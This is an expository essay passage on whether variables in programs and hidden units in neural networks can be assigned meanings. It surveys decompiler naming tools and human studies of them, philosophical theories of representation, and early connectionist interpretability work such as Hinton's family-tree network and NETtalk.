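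If so, more of the surrounding program should help. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tested three language models on 175,864 functions from source code whose names had been deliberately scrambled. The models recovered names best when they could see the function's containing class and code one call away. This is an easier version of the task, because source code preserves more structure than an executable.

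Naming systems also inherit the decompiler's errors. DIRE and DIRTY use the decompiler Hex-Rays, and an evaluation presented at the software-testing conference ISSTA in 2024 found that Hex-Rays output matched the original program's behaviour only about 55 per cent of the time.

### Whether predicted names help people

Pal and colleagues gave decompiled functions to 27 students trained in reverse engineering and asked them to choose the right description of each from four options. The students got 66.7 per cent right when the functions had the names VarBERT predicted and 55.5 per cent right when they had placeholders. They also answered slightly faster with the predicted names. However, the researchers chose functions in which VarBERT got at least 75 per cent of the names right, so the experiment tested only mostly correct names.

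In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), Yang, Grandel and colleagues asked 40 people, mostly students, eight questions about four functions, with or without DIRTY's names and types, which were not selected for accuracy. DIRTY made no significant difference to correctness or speed. In one function, it proposed sensible names for two inputs but swapped them, so the input called cmp, short for "compare", was not the comparison procedure. Almost everyone who saw only placeholders identified the inputs correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got them wrong. One person who got them wrong explained that "the main giveaway is the naming". Those who answered correctly had checked how the code used each input, and one reported ignoring the types.

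Participants still preferred DIRTY's names to placeholders. Those who answered incorrectly tended to trust its types more. Standard measures of similarity to the original names did not predict how well people understood the code. This is a problem for the field, which ranks its systems by such measures.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied a more realistic task. Its 24 novices and 24 experts had to work out how to extract a secret from each of two programs, with a language model available for only one. With the model, novices gained understanding almost twice as fast, which brought them to about the same rate as experts, but experts did not benefit significantly. The study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind those of late 2026, so experts might gain more today.

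People who recovered more names, types and comments by hand tended to understand the programs better, but those inserted by the language model showed no such correlation. This may be because a good name is partly a sign that its writer already understood the code. If so, a machine-written name can't replace the work of understanding the code. Having the model summarise a function before the person renamed it was associated with faster understanding.

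### Information from outside the file

Chen and colleagues describe variable names as technically impossible to recover from a binary, but their tool, DIRTY, can predict them from what programmers called similar variables in other programs. They report a 66.4 per cent success rate, and they can check its predictions because they have the original source. Someone who studies a trained neural network can read every operation exactly, as with a binary, but has no original source to check an interpretation against.

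Predictions of this kind work best for a variable's role. Many programs contain a loop that adds up numbers and counts them, so a model could reasonably call register A "sum" and register B "count". A variable's subject matter is harder to predict. In an example from *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023), a decompiler named a variable n because of its type and the library procedure that used it. The name correctly suggested the length of something, but the programmer had called the variable ip_hdrlen, for the length of the header on a packet of internet data.

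A larger program often contains clues to its subject, such as error messages or calls to a networking library. The only clue in the temperature program is the number 9999. A model trained mostly on school software might name A "gradeTotal", and nothing in the instructions would contradict that name.

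## What makes it true that a variable stands for one thing rather than another?

If the numbers come from a greenhouse, "gradeTotal" is the wrong name for register A, but nothing in the instructions makes it wrong. Philosophers have several theories about what makes such a name right or wrong. They developed most of these theories to explain how thoughts can be about things, but often used computers as a simpler case. Two puzzles about computers show what such a theory has to explain.

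### One program with two subjects

In *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978), the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined two programs, one simulating a game of chess and the other simulating the Six Day War. A machine would go through the same internal states in the same order whichever program it ran. A variable that gives the square of a bishop in one program might give the position of a tank brigade in the other. Fodor was arguing against procedural semantics, the idea that a symbol's meaning is the procedure a program carries out with it, since the two programs carry out the same procedures with symbols that stand for different things.

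Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, credits the suggestion to Georges Rey and adds real cases that come close to it. One method for analysing x-ray images of crystals also solves Sudoku puzzles with a few modifications. The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn once overheard chemists struggling with a molecular structure and thought they were discussing lattice theory, a branch of mathematics. He gave them a solution in terms of lattices, and they understood it as chemistry.

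### One gate with two functions

Each variable in Fodor's program holds the same number on both readings. With a logic gate, even the number an input or output holds can depend on the reading. For example, a gate might have two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage, with the output high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | High read as 1, low as 0 | High read as 0, low as 1 |
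|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If high is 1, this is the truth table for AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high is 0, it is the table for OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

Both readings sort the voltages into the same two groups, so the difference could be dismissed as a swap of labels. *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir, 2022) describes a gate that can be read in ways that group the voltages differently. It has three levels: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low output, and every other combination gives a medium output.

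| Inputs, in either order | Output | Only high read as 1 | Medium and high read as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if medium voltage counts as 0, and OR if it counts as 1. Shagrir pairs it with a similar gate that computes XOR (exactly one input is 1) if medium counts as 0, and OR if it counts as 1. With medium as 0, the pair adds two binary digits, so two high inputs give the digits 1 and 0, which is binary for two. With medium as 1, the same voltages give 1 and 1, and the device is two OR gates side by side. Shagrir needs only the claim that some devices implement more than one computation, which is much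 weaker than Hilary Putnam's and John Searle's claims that almost anything implements almost any computation.

Shagrir concludes that what a device computes depends partly on what its states stand for. A device can implement several computations at once, and people classify it by different ones in different settings. The pair of gates is an adder when someone uses it to add, but not when it does a job that calls for two ORs. The voltages are the same in both settings, so something else must determine which computation counts. Shagrir's answer is content, meaning what the voltages stand for. The gate computes AND if low and medium stand for one thing and high for another, and OR if low stands for one thing and medium and high for another. "Apple" and "orange" would do as well as "green" and "red", provided the same voltages stay together.

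Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo object that the device has a more basic computational structure, the pattern over three levels, which is the same whatever the levels stand for. Shagrir replies by imagining a batch of sensors that all work by computing the same function. If some of them turned out to have an extra voltage level that made no difference to the job, people would still call them computationally equivalent. Coelho Mollo accepts that they differ, since a three-level device can do more. They disagree partly about what the word "computation" means. Dewhurst agrees that nothing makes a gate an AND gate rather than an OR gate until its states have content. That alone is a problem for anyone who hopes to work out the computation first and the content afterwards.

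### Bugs and changes of meaning

Shagrir's argument assumes that a device's states stand for things. A theory of why they do must allow for mistakes. Suppose the loop in the temperature program adds every reading twice, so that after 12, 15 and 18 the variable total holds 90. A programmer would call this a bug, but someone else might say that total now stands for twice the sum and holds the correct value. The theory must explain why the programmer is right, because otherwise it cannot distinguish an error from a change of meaning.

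The same output can be correct or wrong depending on how the numerals are interpreted. Rapaport borrows Michael Rescorla's example of two computers that run the same program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, one in base ten and the other in base thirteen. Given the numerals 115 and 20, both output 5, which is correct in base ten. It is wrong in base thirteen, where the numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1.

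It also matters here whether a theory needs a programmer, because one that does has nothing to offer for a hidden unit.

### What people intend

Most programmers would probably say that `total` stands for a sum of temperatures because they meant it to. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* takes this view of a weather program. A number in the computer's memory stands for the air pressure at a certain place because the program's builders and users give it that meaning. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, makes the same point about the chess computer Deep Junior. Its states represent chess positions because people interpret them that way, and they could have interpreted them differently.

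This view handles both puzzles easily. A chess player and a general could run Fodor's program with different intentions, and an engineer can decide which voltages count as 1. It also explains the bug. The programmer meant total to hold the sum, but it holds something else.

However, people can fail to represent what they mean to represent. Robert Cummins gives an example in *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989). The programmer of a bridge-playing program might say that one of its data structures represents the opponent's hand. If the program fails completely, Cummins thinks the programmer is entitled to say only that they *meant* the structure to represent the hand. Calling an item "K-clubs" doesn't help, because English speakers will take the name to mean the king of clubs whether or not the program uses the item sensibly. This is close to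 McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics.

A defender of the appeal to intentions can reply that intentions set the standard and the code either meets it or doesn't. Floyd's and Hoare's proofs work this way, with the invariant as the standard. But intentions then explain only what a variable is supposed to stand for, and something else must explain when it does stand for that.

A program's user may also lack the relevant intentions. Rapaport recalls teaching a class on spreadsheets without ever having used one, and following an assistant's instructions for filling in three cells without realising that this would add two numbers. The spreadsheet's designers knew what it would do, so their intentions could take the place of his. A hidden unit has no such designers. If the intentions of a researcher who labels the unit later were enough to determine what it stands for, the researcher could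 never mislabel it.

### Mappings that fit the behaviour

Cummins's own theory looks for the missing part in the behaviour of the system. He starts with an adding machine. Addition relates numbers, but the machine has only buttons and a display. Let g be the function from sequences of button presses to displays that the mechanism produces. The machine adds if there is an interpretation I, which assigns numbers to the presses and displays, such that

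g(x) = y exactly when +(I(x)) = I(y).

Pressing the buttons and then reading the display as a number must give the same result as reading the buttons as numbers and then adding them. Hoare's requirement for abstraction functions has the same form, but Hoare assumed that a programmer chooses the function, whereas Cummins only requires that a suitable one exists. Cummins writes that, in the more important sense, the machine "represents numbers because it adds", rather than the other way round. If someone crossed the wires of the display, the symbols would no longer have their usual meanings in that machine, and a user would have to find a new mapping to learn what they stood for.

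No programmer is necessary, and an archaeologist who dug up the machine could work out how to read it. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, gives an example. A machine prints strings made from the ten digits and the signs +, −, ×, ÷ and =. One string is "+1−5940", which is nonsense on the usual reading. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the fifteen meanings among the fifteen symbols. On one of them, the string means 5 = 4 + 7 − 6, and the machine's other strings are true equations too. This reading also supports predictions, which the usual reading does not. If the next string begins "7401", that means "9 − 6 =", so the next symbol should be the one for three.

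Haugeland allows an interpretation to make an occasional equation false, but if it made most of the strings false, it would not be an interpretation. Cummins likewise treats misrepresentation as a matter of degree. Galileo used lines and areas to represent speeds and distances, and this worked well enough for the exceptions to count as errors. But the same figures perfectly represented plane figures in Euclid's geometry. Cummins accepts that for nearly any function a system simulates imperfectly, there is another that it simulates better. The program that adds each reading twice computes sums poorly but computes twice the sum perfectly, so on this theory `total` both misrepresents the sum and correctly represents twice the sum. The mapping doesn't show which of the two the program was supposed to compute.

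The main objection is that mappings are too easy to find. If any one-to-one assignment of numbers counted, an adding machine would also be a multiplying machine. The display 4 would stand for four after someone entered 2 and 2, but for three after they entered 1 and 3. To use this reading, a person would have to ignore the display and do the multiplication themselves. Cummins calls this cheating and requires the interpretation to be "direct", so that the machine does the calculation, but he admits that he cannot define directness. He also has no general account of what is wrong with reading the display 5 as Richard Nixon, except that nothing in the machine corresponds to what happens to Nixon.

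Even with a definition of directness, Fodor's program would still fit both chess and the war, and Shagrir's gate would still fit both AND and OR. Cummins replies that the mapping to numbers explains how a machine adds even if the machine could also be mapped to other things. That seems right, but it makes "this variable stands for a bishop" true only relative to the chess interpretation. Haugeland can narrow the choice for systems with sensors. If a symbol appears whenever a rabbit runs past, it is perverse to read it as a report of a flaming giraffe. Similarly, if Fodor's program took its input from a camera pointed at a chessboard, that would favour the chess interpretation.

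Rapaport (2005), in *Implementation is semantic interpretation*, treats the relation between program and world as one case of a much wider relation, in which something implements an abstraction in a medium. For example, a performance implements a score with an orchestra, and an array implements a stack in a programming language. A student record in a program can then be interpreted as the actual student or, by way of the compiler, as a set of bits. Both interpretations can be correct, so a question about what the record stands for needs to specify which relation is meant. Rapaport suggests that the full relation may also include someone who uses the medium for a purpose, but does not pursue this, so the programmer's role remains unsettled. The treatment of errors is also unsettled, since a footnote leaves open whether a performance with one wrong note is a flawed implementation of the score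 or a failure to implement it.

### A place among other states

A variable's content might instead come from its relations to the rest of the program. On this view, `total` stands for a total because it starts at zero, has each new reading added to it and is finally divided by `count`. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) defends a theory of this kind for thoughts, called conceptual role semantics. Suppose the brain contains the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if … then" if adding "Felix is a cat" tends to produce "Felix is an animal", adding "Felix is not an animal" tends to produce "Felix is not a cat", and so on. Only causes and effects that matter to reasoning and decisions count towards the role.

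Fodor's two programs are a counterexample to the view that internal role alone determines what a variable stands for, because their variables have identical internal roles. Block replies by dividing meaning into an internal role and an external factor that connects it to things in the world. He imagines a person on Earth and an exact physical duplicate on a planet where a different chemical fills the pools and is called "water". If their clothes caught fire, both would jump into the nearest pool, and the same internal role would explain why. But only the person on Earth is thinking about water, because their surroundings differ. Block leaves the details of the external factor to other theories.

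*Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, another of Rapaport's papers, gives the internal part more weight. A person who interprets one set of symbols in terms of another must already understand the second set. If understanding the second set always required a third, the process would never end. Rapaport concludes that we must understand some symbols just by being able to work with them.

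Explaining a variable's meaning by its internal role doesn't require a programmer, but it makes errors hard to account for. A bug that adds each reading twice changes what total does, and therefore changes its role. Block faces a similar problem when one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't. He suggests replacing the choice between same and different meanings with degrees of similarity. The faulty total would then mean nearly the same as the original, but this still wouldn't make 90 the wrong value for it to hold.

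### Information and function

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor rejected all versions of conceptual role semantics and developed an alternative called informational atomism. In *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, Brook and Stainton define the informational approach as the view that content consists only of causal or lawlike relations between words or brain states and the world. On this view, the variable latest would stand for the greenhouse temperature, even if nobody intended it to, because the thermometer makes it rise and fall with that temperature.

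This theory also has trouble explaining error. A temperature of 12 degrees and a stuck thermometer can both cause the variable latest to hold 12, so the theory seems to imply that the value stands for "12 degrees or a stuck thermometer". The value would then be correct even when the thermometer is stuck. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Fred Dretske's solution, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A stuck thermometer still has the function of indicating the temperature, but fails to perform it. People give instruments their functions, but Dretske argued that learning can create one without a designer. If an animal's internal state comes to control a movement because it indicates something useful, such as food, then indicating that thing becomes the state's function.

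Functions can be ambiguous too. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their natural surroundings are usually edible insects. When a scientist throws an inedible pellet past a frog, the frog's visual state is wrong if its function is to detect food, but right if its function is to detect small, dark, moving things. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander chose the second answer, because the visual system has the function of responding to size, darkness and movement, and nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye.

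Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) ties function to the system's overall task. A system has a task function if it reliably produces an outcome that a process such as natural selection or learning has favoured. Its internal states represent whatever they correlate with or structurally resemble, if that correlation or resemblance explains how the system succeeds at the task. Either a programmer or learning with feedback can supply the task.

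Cummins has two objections to theories of this kind. The first is that evolution acts only on physical structure, so it can't favour one of two interpretations that fit the same structure. A robot that picks up rubbish does equally well whether its states represent rubbish or a set of numbers with the same pattern. Defenders of functions have a good reply to this example, since the robot's success depended on actual rubbish, not on numbers. It is harder to separate properties that always occur together, such as "small, dark and moving" and "edible". Cummins's second objection is that functions make content depend on history, whereas the computational approach to the mind explains abilities by present structure. On these theories, an exact copy of the robot that came together by chance would behave identically but represent nothing. Many defenders of functions accept this consequence.

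### Mathematical content and useful patterns

Frances Egan argues that a computational theory of the brain identifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, and that this mathematical content is the same in any environment. She treats statements that the mechanism's states represent edges or distances as a gloss, which scientists add to show how computing the function helps an organism in its usual surroundings. For the temperature program, the sum would be mathematical content, and the description of the numbers as greenhouse temperatures would be part of the gloss. If a thermometer sticks, the program still adds its inputs correctly, so the result is an error only relative to the gloss.

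Shagrir objects that content can affect which mathematical function a component computes. A component might move from a visual system to an auditory one, where its medium voltage now stands for the same thing as its high voltage. It may then compute OR instead of AND, even though it hasn't physically changed. Egan can answer that the theorist chooses how to group the voltages when describing the mechanism, before adding any gloss. The choice would then depend on which description best explains what the mechanism does in the larger system, so it would require a theorist with something to explain but not a programmer.

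Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a general account of when such a description is correct. A pattern is real if someone can use it to describe or predict the data more briefly than by listing each item. The description can be worth using even if it has exceptions, so errors are possible. Haugeland's reading of the strings passes this test, since it predicts what comes after "7401". If two descriptions did equally well, Dennett would say that no further fact makes one of them correct. He also discussed a drinks machine built to accept American quarters and later moved to Panama, where people use it for Panamanian coins of the same size. The state it enters when it accepts a coin indicates a quarter at first and a Panamanian coin after the move, because its job has changed, even if nothing inside the machine has.

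This may be enough for someone who wants to interpret a program, but Dennett's test depends on which data the description has to cover. The program that adds readings twice fits the pattern "twice the sum" perfectly if the data are only its internal states. If the data also include a gardener who reads the printed number as an average temperature and opens the windows, the program is part of a different pattern.

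### A unit that stops at 60

Every theory except the appeal to intentions can apply to hidden units, because mappings, internal relations, correlations and training histories exist without a programmer. But these theories can imply that the same unit stands for different things.

Suppose the single hidden unit in the earlier averaging network, which adds up three readings, can't have an activation above 60. For readings of 25, 30 and 35, its activation should be 90 but stops at 60, so the network gives an average of 20 instead of 30. Does the unit represent the total, sometimes incorrectly, or does it represent the smaller of the total and 60, always correctly?

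Cummins's theory allows both mappings, but the second fits better. The unit's relations to the rest of the network also favour the second, if every detail counts. On a theory based on function, the unit can be wrong, because training kept the weights for helping to produce correct averages, and the unit helped by carrying the total. Dretske and Shea have this kind of feedback in mind. The criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed for representation in language models also include the possibility of such errors.

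Training doesn't always settle what a unit stands for, however. If the network only ever saw cool days, on which the readings never added up to more than 60, the two descriptions agreed on every example. Training then couldn't favour one over the other, just as evolution couldn't separate food from small, dark, moving things. Training may also leave no single unit that stands for the total. In the other averaging network, the total appears only in the sum of two activations, and feedback on the output would preserve that arrangement just as well. A function-based theory could still say that the two units carry the total together, but only if they count as one vehicle.

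## Did early connectionists think hidden units could be read like variables?

In the 1980s, many cognitive scientists began to model thinking with neural networks, which they called connectionist networks. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes the simplest way to store items in a network, which is to give each item its own unit, and calls this a local representation. A distributed representation instead spreads each item over many units and uses each unit for many items.

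A local network, in which each unit represents one concept, would be about as easy to read as a program with well-named variables, but training seldom produced one. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) reported in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that hidden units come to represent important features of a task. Most connectionists accepted that some units could be labelled, but doubted that units in general could be interpreted one at a time. They disagreed about whether patterns over many units could serve as variables instead.

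### A network that learned two family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve members each and family trees of the same shape. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, gave 104 facts. The network received a person and a relationship, and had to turn on the output unit for everyone who fitted. Given Colin and "aunt", for example, it had to turn on the units for both his aunts.

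Each person had their own input unit, so the input did not encode any similarities between people. The 24 person units fed into six hidden units, and further layers combined these with information about the relationship. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network answered all 100 correctly. Hinton trained it twice from different random weights and tested it each time on the four remaining facts. It got all four right the first time and three the second.

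Hinton interpreted the six hidden units from their weights. Only one person's input unit is on at a time, so a hidden unit's response to Colin depends on the single weight from Colin's input unit. Its 24 incoming weights show how it responds to each of the 24 people. One hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input did not contain any of these features.

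Most of the other units did not respond to nationality. An English person and the corresponding Italian therefore had similar patterns, which helped the network apply what it learned about one family to the other. No unit encoded the person's sex, probably because a word like "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer. One of the hidden units for relationships encoded the sex of the answer.

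The generation unit is much like a variable called generation, because its value changes from person to person while its role stays the same. But Hinton was careful about such labels, and suggested that one can list the people for whom a unit is active instead of saying that its activity means a person is old. This avoids the question of whether the network understands what "old" means.

To make the weights easier to read, Hinton also reduced every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update, so that weights that did little to reduce the error would fade. This amounts to penalising the sum of the squared weights. If one unit does a job with a weight w, the penalty is w², but if two units share the job with weights of w/2, the penalty is only w²/4 + w²/4 = w²/2. As a result, the method sometimes spread one feature over two units, which developed similar weights of half the size.

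### A network that learned to pronounce English

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes a larger network, NETtalk. It received seven letters at a time and had to produce the phoneme, or speech sound, for the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. The researchers chose what the input and output units stood for. For example, one output unit stood for whether a sound is voiced.

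They trained the network on 1,000 common words until it chose 95 per cent of phonemes correctly, then recorded the hidden activations for every letter of every word. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active at any time. A few units were easy to label, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg then looked at all 80 hidden units together. They found 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", and calculated each unit's average activation for each pairing. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers. A clustering procedure grouped the closest vectors, then repeatedly joined the closest groups to build a tree. The tree's main division separated all vowels from all consonants. Within the vowels, pairings grouped mostly by letter, while consonants grouped more by similarity of sound.

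Three networks trained from different random starting weights ended up with completely different weights but nearly the same tree. The researchers could not find units in different networks that had the same function, but they could match patterns of activity. This is good evidence that the grouping was not an accident of one training run. However, the analysis used averages, which can hide differences between individual words, and it didn't test whether later units used the groups.

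Even a unit with a clear pattern of responses can be easy to mislabel. *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) describes a network trained to work out the curvature of surfaces from shaded images. Its hidden units responded best to bars and edges of light at particular angles, much like certain cells in the visual cortex. Neuroscientists had widely assumed that those cells detect the boundaries of objects, but the network's units helped measure curvature. To find out what a unit does, a researcher has to know both what it responds to and how the rest of the network uses it.

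### Concepts as patterns

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) rejected the hypothesis that each unit means roughly what a word means. Traditional programs can perform very complex operations on elements with simple meanings. A unit's operation is simple, so Smolensky concluded that its meaning has to be more complicated. In his view, a concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit stands for some finer feature, which he called a subsymbol.

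One of Smolensky's examples is a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. It represented "go" as a large pattern over features of sound such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A concept's pattern could also vary with context. In another example, he took the features for a cup with coffee and removed those for an empty cup. The remaining pattern for coffee included brown liquid touching porcelain, which would not be part of the pattern for coffee in a tin.

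Smolensky also expected that a network would have an exact description only at the level of its units, and that a description in terms of concepts would have to be incomplete, informal or approximate. The temperature program, by contrast, has an exact description in terms of total, count and latest, and its invariant holds on every run. Smolensky recognised that networks might turn out to be just another kind of hardware for exact symbolic programs, and wrote that this would be a "genuine defeat" for the research he was defending.

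He set out this position in his paper but did not try to prove it. He also acknowledged that there was no general method for working out which patterns correspond to which concepts.

### Beliefs in a network

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) drew a more radical conclusion from Smolensky's account. They argued that if human memory works like certain distributed networks, then beliefs do not exist.

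Their argument starts from how people ordinarily explain behaviour. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau also believes the hotel is closed and the train no longer runs. If he concludes the butler is lying, he may have relied on the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train or both. People who explain behaviour this way assume there is a fact about which of these happened. Ramsey and colleagues call this assumption propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs are separate states that have contents and can individually cause other beliefs and actions.

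They trained two small networks to show what a system without such states would be like. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It learned to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", with an output above 0.9 for true and below 0.1 for false. It also correctly classified two sentences it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". Network B learned the same 16 sentences and one more.

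In older computer models of memory, a programmer could add a fact by adding one labelled node and its links, without changing anything else. Networks A and B, by contrast, differed in many places at once. Each weight helped store many sentences, and each sentence depended on many weights. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored sentence "Dogs have fur" caused a particular output. They added that the many networks that store this sentence share nothing that can be described in terms of units and weights.

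Widespread differences between the two networks' weights don't by themselves show how a network stores an extra sentence, because NETtalk's weights differed completely even between networks trained on the same words.

One could reply that Network A does have a separate state for each sentence, which is the pattern over its four hidden units when it processes that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these patterns are momentary, whereas people keep their beliefs while thinking about something else. A network's disposition to produce a pattern does last, but they denied that this disposition was a separate state that could cause anything on its own.

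The philosopher Andy Clark replied that they had described their networks at the wrong level. Cluster analysis had found organisation in NETtalk that nobody could see in its weights, and it might find something similar in a network that stored beliefs. Frances Egan questioned the other half of the argument in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, defending a minimal reading of ordinary belief explanations that assumes little about how the mind is built.

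The answer about momentary patterns is the weakest part of the case when networks are compared with programs, because the value of a variable is momentary too. The sentences stored in Network A's weights are more like the lines of a program than its variables. So even if no single fact has its own place in the weights, the network's activations might still be readable as values.

### Bands of activation

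István Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues reported in 1995 that they could interpret individual hidden units in some detail. They trained a network on 576 short arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", a form called modus ponens. It had to identify each argument's type and say whether it was valid. Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, explains the method:

1. Train the network, then present every argument again and record the activation of each hidden unit.
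2. For each unit, plot one dot per argument along a line from low to high activation.
3. Look for bands, where the dots bunch together with gaps between them.
4. For each band, find the "definite features" of the arguments in it. These are input values that are the same throughout the band, or pairs of inputs that always match or always differ.

One of the ten hidden units had three clear bands:

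| Mean activation | Number of arguments | Connective in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 192 | or |
| 0.11 | 192 | if … then |
| 0.82 | 192 | not both … and |

This unit can be read as a variable with three possible values. However, two of the input units already encoded the connective, so what the unit learned was less hidden than the generations in Hinton's family trees. The first two bands are also close together, and the plot doesn't show whether later units respond differently to 0.03 and 0.11.

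Most of the units were harder to label. In one, 456 of the 576 arguments fell into a band near zero that had no definite features, and the other bands had complicated features. But every valid modus ponens argument produced the same combination of bands across the ten units, and the features of these bands together matched the textbook rule almost exactly. The one substantial difference was that the network didn't check whether "B" was negated in both the first line and the conclusion or in neither. The training arguments never required this check.

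Berkeley concluded that, on a broad definition of "symbol", subsymbols may not be very different from symbols. In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, he suggests that the traditional rules might be the only way to determine validity. If so, the network's resemblance to a textbook would come more from the nature of logic than from how networks work.

The method also depended on an unusual kind of unit. An ordinary unit's activation keeps rising as its summed input rises. Berkeley and colleagues used "value units", whose activation follows a bell curve, peaking when the sum is at a particular value and falling towards zero on both sides. They designed the analysis for these units, so its success was not evidence that the hidden units of most networks would form bands.

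### Comparing networks with different units

Interpreting one network doesn't show that another contains the same thing. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed a way to compare networks that have no units in common and may even have different numbers of units. For each of two networks, they measured the distances between the hidden activation vectors for every pair of inputs, then calculated how strongly the two sets of distances correlated.

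The two averaging networks from earlier can serve as an example. The first has one hidden unit, which holds the total. The second has two, which hold 2r₁ + r₃ and r₂ − r₁. Three sets of readings give these activations:

| Readings | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 15, 18 | 45 | (42, 3) |
| 15, 15, 15 | 45 | (45, 0) |
| 20, 20, 20 | 60 | (60, 0) |

In the first network, the distances between the rows are 0, 15 and 15. In the second, they are about 4.2, 18.2 and 15. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.98, so the networks arrange these inputs in nearly the same way. However, the second network distinguishes the first two sets of readings, which the first network represents identically.

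Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to name colours, using different input codes and different numbers of hidden units. They found that the distances between hidden activations for different colours were often highly correlated across networks. This weakens the claim by Ramsey and colleagues that networks with the same information need not have anything in common. The networks share a pattern of distances, which can't be seen in a list of their weights. But the correlation doesn't show what the activations stand for. Two identical averaging networks would correlate perfectly even if the same numbers were temperatures for one and grades for the other.

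### The argument that networks lack variables

A program can perform the same operation on a variable whatever its value. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that this kind of ability is essential to thought and that connectionist networks could not explain it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known evidence is that people who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". On the traditional view, both thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, and the same operations apply to both. If a network has one unit for each sentence, a designer could include one unit and leave out the other, so the network could represent one sentence without being able to represent the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that labeling the units with the sentences has no effect on how the network runs. Distributed representations don't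 solve the problem by themselves, because if the features of John, loving and Mary are all active at once, the pattern is the same regardless of who loves whom.

Hinton's 1986 paper gives a partial answer by using separate groups of units for the person who acts and the person acted on. John then has one pattern in the first group and a different one in the second. Hinton recognised that this makes it unclear how the John in "John hit Mary" is related to the John in "Mary divorced John". He suggested that a network could also have a single standard pattern for John and a mechanism for translating between the patterns.

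Fodor and Pylyshyn thought connectionists faced a dilemma. If a network has no parts that can be recombined, it can't explain how people think. If it has such parts, it implements a symbolic system, and the symbolic description explains the thinking.

Gary Marcus gave a simpler example in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). The task is to copy a binary number. The network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and it trains only on even numbers, which end in 0:

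| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0010 | 0010 |
| Training | 0110 | 0110 |
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Test: typical human answer | 1111 | 1111 |
| Test: network's answer | 1111 | 1110 |

The reason lies in how backpropagation changes weights. For the weight from unit i to unit j, the change is

Δw = −ε × (error signal at j) × (activation of i),

where ε sets the size of the steps. The last input unit is 0 in every training example, so every change to its weights is 0, and they stay at their small random starting values. The last output unit should always be 0, so training adjusts its other weights to keep it off. The other three output units learn to copy their digits, but they have their own weights, and what they learn has no effect on the last one. A hidden layer doesn't remove the problem, because the last output unit still has separate weights.

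A program can copy any number with the line y := x. The network has learned something closer to "copy three digits and then write 0", which fits the training examples just as well. Marcus argues that people readily choose the general rule, but this kind of network doesn't learn it.

Marcus acknowledged that the result depends on how the network represents the number. If a single input unit holds the whole number as its activation and connects to the output with a weight of 1, the network copies every number correctly, including ones it has never received. The averaging network with one hidden unit for the total works for new readings in the same way. Marcus therefore accepted that networks can have variables. He argued that they need them, and that the popular models of the time, which spread each value over many units, did not have them.

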